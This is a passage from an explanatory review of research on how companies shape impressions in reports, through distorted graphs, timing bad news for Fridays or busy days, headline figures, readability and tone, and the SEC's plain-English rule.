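The new measure separates the trivial error from the serious ones, and it still works when the data don't change. When Mather and colleagues applied it to data from earlier research, it gave slightly stronger results than the old index. They did not present it as definitive. It uses only the first and last bars, so it would miss a dip in the middle that a company had drawn too small.

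### How many graphs are distorted

Researchers generally call a graph materially distorted if its discrepancy index is more than 5 points from zero. The table below gives results from the UK survey of 1989 reports, *A comparative study of the use of financial graphs* (Beattie and Jones, 1997), *Australian financial graphs* (Beattie and Jones, 1999), and Falschlunger and colleagues. Several numbers come from the summary in *Does graph disclosure bias reduce the cost of equity capital?* (Muiño Vázquez and Trombetta, 2007).

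| Annual reports | Companies | Graphs materially distorted | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1989 | 240 | 30% | Flattering distortions three times as likely as unflattering ones |
| US, 1990 | 85 | 24% | Changes exaggerated by 16% on average |
| UK, 1990 | 91 | 24% | Changes exaggerated by 7% on average |
| Australia, 1991 | 100 | 34% | 21% flattering, 13% unflattering |
| Europe, seven years | 50 | About 30% | Positive trends much more often exaggerated than understated |

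The cut-off of 5 is strict. If profit rises by 10 percent and the first bar is 5 centimetres tall, the second bar reaches the cut-off when it is a quarter of a millimetre too tall. Some of these "material" distortions are probably errors in drawing or measuring. But such errors should make results look worse about as often as they make them look better, so the imbalance between flattering and unflattering distortions is better evidence of impression management than the total number.

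Even the imbalance could partly come from carelessness. Starting an axis above zero exaggerates both rises and falls, so if companies mostly graph figures that have improved, designers who cut the axis to save space will mostly produce flattering graphs unintentionally. Beattie and Jones (1994), in *Information design and manipulation*, found that companies were three times as likely to exaggerate a favourable trend as to understate it, which we would also expect from careless designers working with a flattering selection. Falschlunger and colleagues conclude that companies distort graphs on purpose. Checking whether companies play down unfavourable trends would test that better, because cutting the axis makes those trends look worse.

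The share of distorted graphs also varies widely between the studies Bravo reviewed, from 19.4 percent in Norway in 2014 to 73 percent in Portugal in 2009. Norway was the only exception to the pattern of distortions favouring the company. Some studies cover only key financial graphs and others cover every graph in the report, which makes their totals hard to compare.

Average distortion is even less reliable, because a few graphs of nearly flat data can dominate it. If the Journal of Accountancy's example appeared among 99 graphs with no distortion, the average index would be about 51. Muiño Vázquez and Trombetta studied 259 annual reports by 68 Spanish companies from 1996 to 2002, and found an average flattering distortion of 56 and an average unflattering distortion of 5. On the new measure, which gives a more reliable comparison, average flattering distortion exceeded the cut-off of 0.025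 for 38 percent of the companies, and average unflattering distortion exceeded it for 11 percent.

The Spanish companies that disclosed more information also used more graphs and distorted them more. A distorted graph is therefore not a reliable sign of a secretive company.

### Do distorted graphs mislead readers?

Muiño Vázquez and Trombetta cite a 1986 experiment by Taylor and Anderson in which people formed a far more favourable view of a company from flattering graphs than from accurate ones. In *Measurement distortion of graphs in corporate reports* (2002), Beattie and Jones found that distortions of more than 10 percent affected readers' perceptions. The average exaggeration in the 1989 UK reports was 10.7 percent, close to the level at which readers begin to be misled.

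But a single threshold can't apply to every graph. If profit rises by 10 percent and the bar grows by 11 percent, the distortion is 10 percent. Yet if the first bar is 5 centimetres tall, the second is only half a millimetre too tall. The same distortion is much easier to see when profit has doubled.

A reader can usually find the correct numbers elsewhere in the report, and sometimes beside the graph. Muiño Vázquez and Trombetta doubt that this fully corrects the first impression, because of anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure that comes to mind and adjust it too little. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The number on the wheel influenced their estimates. A flattering graph near the front of a report might have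 a similar effect on someone who reads the accounts later. This is an argument by analogy, since the participants in the experiment had no correct figure to consult.

Accurate graphs can help readers. In a 1989 study by DeSanctis and Jarvenpaa, people made more accurate decisions when they had graphs as well as tables. Other studies comparing graphs with tables found no significant difference in people's decisions.

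Share prices give less sign that distortion works. Muiño Vázquez and Trombetta first estimated each Spanish company's cost of equity, the return that investors require for holding its shares. A lower cost means that investors will pay more for the same expected profits. The estimate comes from the share price and analysts' forecasts of earnings per share:

cost of equity = √[(forecast for the second year − forecast for the first year) / share price]

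If the shares cost €50 and analysts forecast earnings per share of €5.00 and then €5.50, the estimated cost of equity is √(0.50 / 50), or 10 percent. Companies with more flattering graphs had a lower estimated cost of equity, but only if they disclosed relatively little. Among companies that disclosed a lot, distortion could raise the cost. Muiño Vázquez and Trombetta had predicted that extra information would help readers detect a distorted graph, and that readers who detected one would trust the whole report less.

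But the estimated cost of equity can change even if the share price doesn't. If analysts raise only the first forecast, from €5.00 to €5.10, the estimate falls to about 8.9 percent. So the graphs may have influenced analysts without leading investors to pay too much. Muiño Vázquez and Trombetta also compared the share returns that investors actually earned after the reports came out, and the effect of distortion disappeared. They conclude that distorted graphs may mislead individuals without affecting the market as a whole.

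### Sustainability reports and the rules for graphs

*Investigating Presentational Change in UK Annual Reports* found that every company in its sample of 2004 reports used graphs, but graphs of key financial figures had become slightly less common as companies graphed other aspects of their operations. Sustainability reports, which describe companies' effects on the environment and society, give them even more to graph.

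Companies can distort graphs in sustainability reports in the same ways. If a company's emissions fall from 100,000 to 95,000 tonnes and the graph's axis starts at 90,000, the second bar is half the height of the first, although emissions have fallen by only 5 percent. Readers may also find such a graph harder to put in context than a financial one. Ramassa, Bonollo and Ferrari (2026), in *Impression management in financial and sustainability reporting*, note that sustainability reports have had little regulation and are difficult to compare between companies.

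There is still little research on these graphs. Ramassa and colleagues reviewed 92 articles on impression management and found that researchers had shifted their attention towards sustainability reports since 2010. But fewer than a quarter of the empirical articles covered graphs or other visual elements, and those mainly concerned financial reports. Relatively few studies of either kind of report have examined the effects on readers.

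The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the International Financial Reporting Standards, requires depictions to be neutral, meaning "not slanted, weighted, emphasised, de-emphasised or otherwise manipulated". Melis and Aresu point out that a company that graphs only its good years violates this general principle, even though selectivity is legal. But as of 2015, according to Falschlunger and colleagues, neither the board nor its American counterpart had issued specific guidance on how to draw graphs.

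Auditors are not required to audit graphs either. International auditing standards treat graphs as "other information" outside the financial statements, according to Bravo. The American rule that Merkl-Davies and Brennan described in 2007 required auditors to consider whether the presentation of such information, and not just its figures, was materially inconsistent with the financial statements. In principle, an auditor could object to a badly drawn bar even if the number printed above it was correct. Beattie and Jones called for clearer responsibilities for directors and auditors in 1992 and again in 1997, and Bastardo recommended in 2015 that auditors examine financial graphs.

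## Do companies release or place bad news where fewer people will notice it?

Companies tend to announce worse results on Fridays and on days when many other companies report, and perhaps after the market closes. They also put good news at the top of their press releases. It is much less clear that this fools investors, who seem to be about as attentive on Fridays as on other days.

### How a quiet day could help a manager

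In Bloomfield's account, investors leave a footnote unread because reading it would take too much effort. Researchers who study the timing of announcements assume that investors have limited attention, so an investor who is busy with something else may miss an earnings announcement even if it takes only a minute to read.

DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, model how share prices respond to earnings news when some investors are distracted. Distracted investors value the shares as if the company had announced nothing. Attentive investors trade on the news, but they dislike risk, so they don't trade enough for the price to reflect it fully. Suppose bad results cut the value of a share from $100 to $90, and distraction delays 40 percent of the price response on a Tuesday and 60 percent on a Friday. The price falls at once to $94 on the Tuesday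 or $96 on the Friday, and in both cases reaches $90 some weeks later.

The extra $2 helps a manager who will sell shares, or whose company will issue them, before the price catches up, but not one who cares only about the price next year. In the model, even managers who would benefit choose the quiet day only if the news is bad enough, because distracted investors face more uncertainty and so pay a little less for the shares whatever the news is.

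### Weaker reactions on Fridays

DellaVigna and Pollet tested the model on 143,583 quarterly announcements from 1995 to mid-2006. Only 5.7 percent of them came on a Friday. They measured each surprise as the gap between actual earnings and analysts' median forecast, divided by the share price, and sorted the surprises into 11 groups.

When companies reported between Monday and Thursday, shares in the two best groups returned 5.8 percentage points more than shares in the two worst over the two days around the announcement. When they reported on a Friday, the gap was 4.9 points. Over roughly the next 75 trading days, the gap widened by another 4.5 points for Monday-to-Thursday announcements and by 8 points for Friday announcements. Trading volume was 8 percent lower around Friday announcements.

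This is what we would expect if investors were distracted, but two details fit less well with the idea that managers profit from the distraction. Investors' initial underreaction was mostly to good news, so a manager with bad news gained less than the averages suggest. And most of the extra drift after Friday announcements appeared only after about 30 trading days, so investors did not just catch up the following Monday. DellaVigna and Pollet suggest that investors notice what they missed only when something else makes them look at the company again.

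In November 2002, much of South Korea's financial industry moved from a six-day to a five-day working week, which made Friday the last working day. Kim and Wie (2015), in *The Five-Day Workweek System and Investor Inattention on Friday Earnings Announcements*, found that the immediate share price reaction was stronger for Friday news than for other news before the change, and weaker after it. Friday news also went from better than average to worse than average. However, the earlier period contains only 17 Fridays with announcements. Most of those announcements were for the fourth quarter, which Korean companies customarily reported on Fridays, so the kind of news released on Fridays changed along with the working week.

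### Are the companies different, or the day?

Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) argue in *Are Friday announcements special?* that the American result comes from comparing different companies. For example, small companies' shares might move 5 percent on an earnings surprise and large companies' shares 6 percent, whatever the day. If only small companies announced on Fridays, the average reaction would be 5 percent on Fridays and closer to 6 percent on other days, even though no investors were distracted.

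Michaely and colleagues first compared companies that had announced on a Friday at least once with companies that never had, using only announcements made from Monday to Thursday. The market reacted less to the Friday announcers on those days too, whether the news concerned earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share buybacks or share issues. Among the Friday announcers alone, the market reacted as strongly to Friday news as to news on other days. Vedrashko (2016), summarising the work, likens the original comparison to a study of prostate cancer that includes women, because it included companies that never announced on a Friday.

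DellaVigna and Pollet conceded that they could not fully control for differences between companies. But correcting for those differences may not overturn their finding, which concerned earnings announcements. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021) retested the Friday effect in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?* and found that in the United States it disappeared for every kind of announcement except earnings. They found no Friday effect in Australia.

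Friday evening may be a special case. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), Michaely and colleagues split each weekday by time of day and found the worst earnings news on Friday evenings. Share prices drifted most after these announcements, and insiders traded in the direction of the news. Companies also announced later in the evening than on other days, were less likely to hold an earnings call, and were more likely to undergo a major restructuring afterwards. The insiders' trades are hard to explain if the announcements were late only because finance staff were tired.

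### Counting who is paying attention

Share prices react for many reasons, so they are an indirect measure of attention. In *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015) measured attention more directly. For 120,165 announcements between 2000 and 2011, they counted news articles in the first 24 hours and measured how quickly analysts revised their forecasts. For some of those years, they also had data on downloads of the announcement from EDGAR and Google searches for the company's ticker symbol. They compared each company with itself at other times. The last row of the table shows how much worse the earnings surprise was, converted to a $50 share.

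| | After the market closes | Friday | Busiest days rather than quietest |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | −7% | No clear difference | −12% |
| Speed of analysts' revisions | −7% | No clear difference | −4% |
| EDGAR downloads | −19% | Higher | −30% |
| Google searches | No clear difference | No clear difference | −2% |
| Earnings surprise | 3.5 cents worse | 9.5 cents worse | About 5 cents worse |

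deHaan and colleagues describe the Friday surprises as 190 percent worse than average, which sounds dramatic because the average surprise was only about −5 cents on a $50 share.

Companies therefore released their worst news on Fridays, even though attention was no lower then. Managers may wrongly expect less attention on Fridays, or they may have another reason for choosing them. The choice can also backfire. When a company scheduled its announcement for a Friday, its shares returned 0.28 percentage points less than the market over the three days around the scheduling notice, perhaps because investors expected bad news.

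Releasing bad news on a Friday may work better on the general public. Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) quotes a study in which people shared drug-safety alerts 34 percent less on social media when regulators issued them on a Friday, and the alerts also received less news coverage.

deHaan and colleagues found a further way to lower attention, which is to give less notice. Companies typically fix the date two weeks ahead, when most already know their results. They gave shorter notice when the news was worse, and after short notice analysts revised their forecasts more slowly and people downloaded fewer announcements.

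### The dispute over after-hours releases

By 2011 only about 2 percent of companies announced earnings during trading hours, so nearly all were choosing between early morning and evening. Gennotte and Trueman (1996), in *The Strategic Timing of Corporate Disclosures*, argued on theoretical grounds that prices absorb earnings news better while the market is open, so managers should save bad news for the evening.

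Doyle and Magilke challenged the evidence for this in 2009. Many companies always announce at the same time of day, so if weaker companies happen to favour evenings, evening news will be worse on average even if no manager chose the time to hide bad news. *Are managers strategic in reporting non-earnings news?* (Segal and Segal, 2016) explains that Doyle and Magilke therefore studied only companies that switched times, and found that these were no more likely to report bad news after the market closed than before it opened.

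deHaan and colleagues got a different answer from a larger sample, in which news did get worse when companies switched to evenings. But the difference was no longer statistically significant in the smaller set of announcements for which they knew how much notice the company had given. It is also doubtful that evenings are a good hiding place, because investors have all night to read the results. Lyle, Rigsby and colleagues (2018), in *The Speed of the Market Reaction to Pre-Open versus Post-Close Earnings Announcements*, found that the market reacts more slowly to results published just before the opening bell. A manager who wanted a slow reaction would do better to publish at breakfast.

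Segal and Segal avoided the problem of fixed schedules by studying news other than earnings. Companies must file a Form 8-K with the SEC within four business days of a major event, such as a bankruptcy or a large write-down, and few companies can plan for these events. Segal and Segal scored forms from 2005 to 2013 with Loughran and McDonald's word lists, leaving out companies that never varied their timing. Companies filed more negative news after the stock market closed than at other times. The pattern was clearest among companies with listed shares, which suggests that managers were trying to protect the share price, since unlisted companies have no daily share price.

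The listed companies seem to have gained nothing from filing bad news after hours, since their shares fell just as far as when they filed it at other times. Segal and Segal suggest that managers keep doing it because they never see how investors would have reacted at another time.

### Which claims survive

The evidence that companies release bad news when fewer people will notice it is strongest for busy days. Attention is lower on those days by all four of deHaan's measures, and the news companies release is somewhat worse. After-hours releases also get less attention, but researchers disagree about whether managers choose them for bad news. Companies release worse earnings on Fridays, but there is little evidence that investors pay less attention then, except perhaps in the evening.

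Investors' limited attention is easier to establish than deliberate hiding by managers. *Attention to Market Information and Underreaction to Earnings on Market Moving Days* (2018) found more drift in share prices after earnings announcements that fell on days when the whole market moved sharply, mainly when the earnings were disappointing. Managers who set the date two weeks ahead can hardly foresee such days, so their choice of date is unlikely to explain the result.

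Companies also gain less from a delay than they used to. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, examined trades in 50 heavily traded American stocks from 2008 to 2020. Share prices jumped in more than 90 percent of the after-hours sessions in which companies announced earnings. After 2015, investors could no longer reliably profit from trading on the earnings surprise after paying the gap between buying and selling prices.

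A manager of a large company probably can't count on the delay that DellaVigna and Pollet measured in data ending in 2006, but smaller companies may be different. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?*, Charles Martineau found in 2022 that drift had vanished by 2006 for all but the smallest companies. Two later papers reported that drift still exists. When Avanidhar Subrahmanyam repeated the analysis from one of them without the smallest companies, which make up about 3 percent of the market's value, the t-statistic fell from 2.18 to 1.43.

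### Headlines and opening paragraphs

Managers have more control over what goes first in a press release than over how busy investors are. The American Accounting Association's *Take heed when companies flaunt strong numbers in headlines of earnings announcements* (2018) describes a study by Xuan Huang, Alex Nekrasov and Siew Hong Teoh of more than 17,000 annual earnings releases. About 28 percent had at least one performance figure in the headline, such as "earnings per share up 16.5%". The other headlines had only general text or mentioned results without a number.

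When earnings beat forecasts, one extra number in the headline increased the usual price rise by about a third over three days. Within 60 days, the price had fallen by more than the extra gain. Companies that put more numbers in the headline also had profits that faded sooner, and their insiders sold more shares in the following month. Headline numbers were less common just before executives received stock options, when a lower price would have benefited them.

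These findings are much like those on abnormal tone and, again, some of the shares may already have been overpriced. The headline numbers had no such effect when companies only just met forecasts or missed them. Headline numbers may help a manager make temporary success look lasting, but there is little sign that they can hide a bad year.

Cheng, Roulstone and Van Buskirk (2018), in *Are Investors Influenced by the Order of Information in Earnings Press Releases?*, reached a kinder conclusion about the text below the headline. They scored the tone of every sentence in quarterly releases and calculated:

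emphasis on good news = tone of the first part − tone of the whole release

If the opening has a tone of 1.5 percent and the whole release has a tone of 0.5 percent, the emphasis score is one percentage point. Moving a paragraph about a factory closure from the top to the bottom raises the emphasis score, even if the wording stays the same.

On average, companies put their good news first. But those that showed signs of opportunism, such as often only just meeting forecasts or later having to correct their accounts, did so no more than others. Companies emphasised good news more when investors were too pessimistic about future earnings. Share prices rose when companies emphasised good news, and kept rising until the next earnings announcement. If the order had misled investors, prices should have fallen back.

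The two studies measure different things, so both may be right. A manager can order paragraphs by importance and still choose a flattering number for the headline. Order can also influence readers without informing them. Cheng and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Elliott in which nonprofessional investors (people who invest for themselves without training as analysts) rated a company's earnings more highly when the release emphasised adjusted profit over the official figure. The participants did not seem to regard the emphasised figure as more informative, so Elliott attributed the higher ratings to an unintended mental effect.

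### Moving an item in the accounts

A company can also move a cost to a less prominent line. Suppose it has revenue of $100 million, ordinary costs of $90 million and a one-off charge of $2 million. Its core profit, which excludes one-off items, is $10 million and its final profit is $8 million. If it relabels $1 million of ordinary costs as one-off, core profit rises to $11 million but final profit stays at $8 million. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which McVay found that managers moved costs this way to meet analysts' forecasts, which are usually of core profit.

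The notes are less prominent than the main statements, and loss-making companies have longer notes in Li's data, but that doesn't show that they moved bad news there. To show that, a researcher would have to follow an item from year to year and check whether companies moved it out of the main statements when it became embarrassing and back when it improved.

### Hiding or habit

Most changes to announcement dates are innocent. In a given year, 82 percent of the companies deHaan and colleagues studied changed the weekday of their announcement at least once, often to fit executives' schedules. IBM reports on the fifteenth or sixteenth working day and generally avoids Mondays, Fridays and holidays, so its weekday changes with the calendar. These harmless changes make it harder to notice when a manager moves a date because of the news. In a 1994 survey by Chen and Mohan, more than a third of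 respondents said they would change the date depending on the news.

A company would appear to be hiding bad news if it changed its usual reporting time after managers knew the results, particularly if it moved good news in the other direction. Reporting every quarter on a Friday evening, whatever the results, is only a habit. deHaan and colleagues found companies moving bad news to busier days and good news to quieter ones. The same test would work for drafting. If a company writes the headline "profit up 12%" after good years and "company announces annual results" after bad ones, house style can't explain the difference.

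To test whether timing changes how investors react, researchers need announcement dates that managers did not choose. Some companies always report on the same day of the same week, such as the Friday of the fourth week after the quarter ends. They therefore report earlier or later relative to other companies depending on which weekday the month begins. A 2019 paper by Suzie Noh, Eric So and Rodrigo Verdi, as described by CXO Advisory, used these shifts to study the order in which companies announce. The shifts affect good and bad news alike, so a weaker reaction on the less favourable dates could not be due to managers saving their worst results for those dates.

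## Do length, difficulty and tone change what readers conclude?

In experiments, people react less strongly to a company's news, good or bad, when the text is hard to read. A positive tone can win over inexpert readers but put experts off. Evidence from share trading is harder to interpret, but most of it suggests that small investors cope worse than professionals with long, difficult or overly positive reports.

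### Clear writing strengthens the reaction

*Processing Fluency and Investors' Reactions to Disclosure Readability* (Rennekamp, 2012) tested how the readability of a company disclosure changed small investors' valuations. Those who read the clearer of two versions raised their valuations more when the news was good and cut them more when it was bad. A company with bad news would therefore have kept a higher valuation with the harder text.

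Rennekamp explains the effect by processing fluency, a term from psychology for the feeling that something is easy to take in, rather than by better understanding of clear text. People tend to trust text more when it feels easy to read, usually without noticing why. Participants who found the disclosure easy to read were more inclined to rely on it, so they moved their valuations further.

When Rennekamp made participants aware that disclosures vary in readability, those who had read the clearer version revised their valuations to be less extreme. This fits the explanation, because readers should rely less on a feeling of ease once they know it may come from the writing style. But the participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint to change their answers.

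### Making only the bad news hard to read

Hard-to-read text weakens readers' reactions to good news as well as bad, so a company with both would do best to write clearly about the good news and obscurely about the bad. Mixed results are common. Tan, Wang and Zhou (2015), in *How Does Readability Influence Investors' Judgments?*, cite a sample of 52,123 annual results in which 37 percent either beat analysts' forecasts but fell from the year before, or rose but missed the forecasts. They also give the example of United Airlines, which made an operating loss in the last quarter of 2012 and put the good news in easy-to-read bullet points in its press release.

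To test whether this works, Tan and colleagues gave MBA students a four-paragraph earnings release based on a real company. The release compared the quarter's results with the company's own earlier forecast and with the same quarter a year before, and each comparison could be good or bad. The paragraph comparing results with the previous year used either long sentences adapted from real releases or short sentences with a table or bullet points. The students then judged how the company would perform in future.

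| Compared with last year | Compared with the company's forecast | Effect of making the paragraph about last year clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Missed | Students judged the company more favourably |
| Worse | Beat | Students judged the company less favourably |
| Better | Beat | No effect |
| Worse | Missed | No effect |

A company with mixed results could therefore soften a bad comparison by obscuring only its paragraph. When both comparisons were good or both were bad, the students could get the message from the rest of the release. In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues varied the style of the comparison with the forecast instead, and clearer good news again led to more favourable judgements.

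A readability score for the whole document could easily miss this tactic. If three paragraphs have a Fog score of 14 and the one with the bad news scores 20, the average is 15.5, the same as if all four scored 15.5. Li and most later researchers scored whole reports or whole sections, so the small average differences they found may hide larger ones in the paragraphs that matter.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the students were responding to how easy the text felt to read (its fluency) or to how well they understood it. Understanding explained their responses and fluency did not, the opposite of what Rennekamp found. Tan and colleagues suggest that clear writing improves understanding when a release reports conflicting results, whereas Rennekamp's participants may have had a consistent message they could follow in either version. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because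 fluency also had no effect on the students whose release was consistent. It may be that one dense paragraph is too little to change how easy a whole release feels to read.

Both experiments are stronger evidence that readability matters than of why it matters, because researchers can randomly assign what people read but not how they feel or how well they understand it. The bullet points and tables in the clearer version of the students' release may also have caused part of the effect. Layout and the shape of a graph can each influence readers on their own.

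### When difficult text backfires

In an earlier experiment, published in 2014, Tan and colleagues varied the tone of the first part of an earnings release and the readability of the later part. Tone had a larger effect when the later part was hard to read. Positive language then led less sophisticated investors to expect higher earnings and more sophisticated investors to expect lower ones. A reader who can't follow the details has to rely more on the general impression, while an expert may take positive but hard-to-read text as a sign that something is wrong.

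Asnaashari, Daghani and Sajadi (2024) also found that experts and non-experts responded differently to changes in the wording of bad news. Readability had a larger effect than positive tone on how people processed the news.

Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp found in 2017 that people who had read a hard-to-read disclosure also relied more on information from outside the company. Suppose an investor would value a company's shares at $20 based on its report and $14 based on an independent article. If the investor gives the report three-quarters of the weight, the combined estimate is $18.50. If the report is so dense that the investor gives it only half the weight, the estimate falls to $17. Obscure writing would therefore work best for a company that few outsiders write about, though readers can now also get a machine-written summary of the report itself.

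Readers may also trust the managers less, but the evidence for this is weak. Rennekamp found no direct link between readability and how credible managers seemed, only an indirect one through how easy the text felt to read. A manager who obscures bad news probably risks more by driving readers to other sources than by seeming dishonest.

### What small investors do with their money

Experiments like these can show that the writing caused the difference, because the researcher decides who reads which version and keeps the facts the same. But the participants have little or nothing at stake, and the release Tan and colleagues used had only four paragraphs, while a typical 10-K now takes hours to read. Participants also have to give an answer, whereas a real investor who doesn't understand a report can choose not to trade the shares.

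Miller (2010), in *The Effects of Reporting Complexity on Small and Large Investor Trading*, found less trading around longer and less readable filings, apparently because small investors traded less. The pattern appeared both between companies and as the complexity of a company's filings changed over time, so it doesn't just reflect a lasting dislike of certain companies. Events during the year could still explain it. For example, a company that has just taken over a rival will file a more complicated report, but small investors may stay away because of the takeover itself.

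Avoiding a stock is also different from being misled about it. An investor who doesn't trade can't overpay, though one who already owns the shares may hold them for too long. Tan and colleagues cite You and Zhang (2009), who found that investors underreacted to hard-to-read 10-Ks. Bloomfield would predict this, and it is closer to evidence that difficult text delays investors' reaction to bad news.

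*Individual investors and financial disclosure* (Lawrence, 2013) used data on individual investors' accounts and found that they invested more in companies with clear and concise disclosures. They also earned higher returns when disclosures were clearer and more concise, which suggests that clear reports help them make money. The preference for clear disclosures was weaker among people who traded often or were financially literate, as we would expect if it arose because other reports were harder to read.

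Lawrence infers that clear reports reduce individuals' disadvantage against better-informed traders. Li's results count against the simpler explanation that shares in companies with clear reports did better for everyone, since neither the Fog score nor the length of a report predicted later returns in the market as a whole. But Lawrence's data came from the customers of a single broker between 1994 and 1996, when EDGAR was new and most people still had to go to some trouble to get a filing.

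Clearer reports can help only people who use them. *Why Do Individual Investors Disregard Accounting Information?* (Blankespoor, deHaan and colleagues, 2019) studied individual investors who had earnings information readily available in news articles. It found no evidence that they used this information when they traded, though they did respond to the past share returns printed in the same articles. If that is typical, many individual investors would ignore a loss even if the company reported it in one plain sentence.

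### Who buys when managers sound too positive?

When someone loses money on a trade because of a misleading tone, someone else is usually on the other side. Baginski, Demers and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistic tone and the small trader*, looked for both sides in trading around managers' published profit forecasts and measured the abnormal tone of each forecast.

When a forecast's abnormal tone was more positive, small investors bought more shares on balance, while larger investors tended to sell. Shares returned less after those forecasts, as Huang and colleagues had found for press releases. If a small investor buys $10,000 of shares from a fund after a very positive forecast, and the shares do 2 percent worse than they otherwise would have, the small investor is $200 worse off and the fund has avoided that loss. Baginski and colleagues describe the total transfer from small to large investors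 as economically significant.

But they couldn't see who was trading, so they treated small trades as trades by small investors. Jain, Khizer and Thirumalai (*Retail Investors and Textual Disclosures*) object that large investors often split their orders into small pieces. If funds split their purchases and sales equally often, this would only make the groups look more alike. It would be a serious problem if funds mostly split their orders when buying after positive forecasts, because their purchases would then look like small investors' mistakes.

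The Bombay Stock Exchange avoids the problem because it records what kind of investor placed each order. In a preliminary 2020 draft, Jain and colleagues combined its records for 2009 to 2016 with transcripts of Indian companies' earnings calls. An optimistic tone was again a bad sign, as the next quarter's earnings were lower by 5.7 percent of their average after calls at the 75th percentile of optimism than after calls at the 25th. Yet the share price rose by an extra 1.4 percent over three days for the more optimistic calls. Individual investors, however, sold on balance after optimistic calls.

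Jain and colleagues conclude that tone does not necessarily mislead individual investors. They may be right, but investors who like to take a profit after a price rise would also have sold, even if they noticed nothing about the call. The result also seems to come from the larger individual shareholders. Those who held at least 100,000 rupees of a company's share capital owned less of it when the tone was more optimistic, while smaller shareholders' stakes showed no clear relationship with tone. The people in the Indian data who avoided the mistake may therefore differ from the small traders in the American study. Someone must have bought the shares they sold, so if tone did mislead buyers in India, those buyers probably included professionals.

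### What analysts notice

Professional analysts handle difficult language on earnings calls well, according to Bushee and Huang's *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*. Managers' Fog scores, which measure how hard their language is to read, have an information component and an obfuscation component that predict earnings growth in opposite directions. Analysts revised their forecasts correctly in response to both.

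Share prices reflected the obfuscation during the call, so managers gained little from it. Prices took longer to reflect the informative complexity, but this delay disappeared when buy-side investors, who work for funds that own shares, asked questions on the call. Asking questions may help these investors understand technical answers, but they may also choose to join the calls of companies they already understand well.

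These results seem to conflict with You and Zhang's finding that investors underreacted to unreadable 10-Ks. This may be because analysts can question a manager on a call, and everyone can hear the manager avoid the question, while readers of a 10-K have only the text. Even so, Chen found that analysts' forecasts didn't account for self-serving attributions.

### Rewording thousands of earnings calls

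Researchers would ideally hold the same earnings call twice in different words, combining the control of an experiment with the scale of market data. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, tried to simulate this with a language model, using only the managers' prepared remarks from 35,203 annual-results calls by 5,370 US companies.

Matera first hid every number in the remarks and converted each text into 768 values that represent its meaning. Matera then trained a model on the older 70 percent of the data to predict, from these values and 446 financial measures, the forecasts that analysts issued within 15 days of a call. A similar model predicted the companies' later earnings. The language model Llama 3 then rewrote the remarks to sound, for example, more optimistic or more uncertain, with instructions to keep the figures unchanged. Matera ran the new versions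 through both models and measured how much the predictions changed.

The table gives the average changes, converted to cents of earnings per share for a $50 share.

| What the rewriting emphasised | Change in analysts' predicted forecast | Change in predicted earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | +17 cents | +13 cents |
| Confidence | +3 cents | +13 cents |
| Guidance about the future | +5 cents | +10 cents |
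| Uncertainty | −5 cents | −21 cents |

Matera concludes that analysts overreact to optimism and underreact to talk of risk and uncertainty. The second conclusion is safer, because at least some of the paper's other figures look like copying errors. The paper prints the same earnings effect, 0.2576% of the share price, for optimism and for confidence, and its figures for a sixth kind of rewriting repeat those for guidance with one sign reversed. The figures for uncertainty don't have this problem, and the gap between forecasts and earnings is much wider for uncertainty.

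No human analyst read the reworded calls. The model predicts what analysts would forecast after a call worded that way, based on their forecasts after real calls. In real calls, managers tend to sound optimistic when they have reason to be, and analysts may know the reason from other sources. The model also predicts higher earnings for the optimistic version, even though rewording a transcript can't change what the company later earns. Both columns therefore show which forecasts and earnings have usually followed such language, after allowing for the financial measures, and not what the language caused.

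The comparison between the columns is still useful. If uncertain language usually comes before a large fall in earnings and analysts lower their forecasts only slightly, they are probably giving that language too little weight, whatever made the managers sound uncertain. But the rewriting pushed the calls towards extremes, and a prediction model is less reliable for texts unlike those it was trained on. Language also added little to the financial measures. For forecasts one year ahead, it raised the share of variation the model explained from 68.5 to 69.4 percent.

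The rewriting also changed some facts. In one of Matera's examples, a quarter that was "in line with our expectations" became one that was "excellent, surpassing expectations". The numbers are the same, but the second version reports a better quarter, so a sensible analyst would raise a forecast after hearing it. Matera used Llama 3 both to rewrite the calls and to check them, and discarded those that failed, but a model may overlook the kinds of mistake it makes.

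Matera considers a real experiment infeasible because analysts would have to forget the original call before hearing the new one. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving different analysts different versions of a call from an invented company, much as Barton and Mercer varied the excuse for a bad result. The researchers would also need to check by hand that all versions contained the same factual claims.

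## Do plain-language rules and outside assurance make reports clearer?

Plain-language rules can make reports clearer. The documents covered by the SEC's 1998 rule became easier to read, but the improvement faded after a few years. Outside assurance adds little clarity, because auditors check management's prose mainly for conflicts with the accounts. The laws that now apply to AI safety documents prohibit some misleading statements but don't require plain writing or a balanced account.

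### What the plain English rule requires

The rule applies to prospectuses, the documents in which companies describe themselves to investors when they sell new shares or bonds. Under the SEC's *Plain English Disclosure* (1998), companies must write the cover pages, the summary and the risk factors according to six principles:

- short sentences
- concrete, everyday words
- the active voice
- tables or bullet points for complicated material, where possible
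- no legal jargon or highly technical terms
- no multiple negatives

The SEC's *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 7 (CF)* (1998) compares two descriptions of Computational Systems, a maker of industrial instruments. In its 10-K, which the plain-English rule did not cover, the company said it sold "an integrated family of advanced predictive maintenance products and services". In a merger document written in plain English, it said it sold instruments that "help companies determine when their industrial machines are in need of repair".

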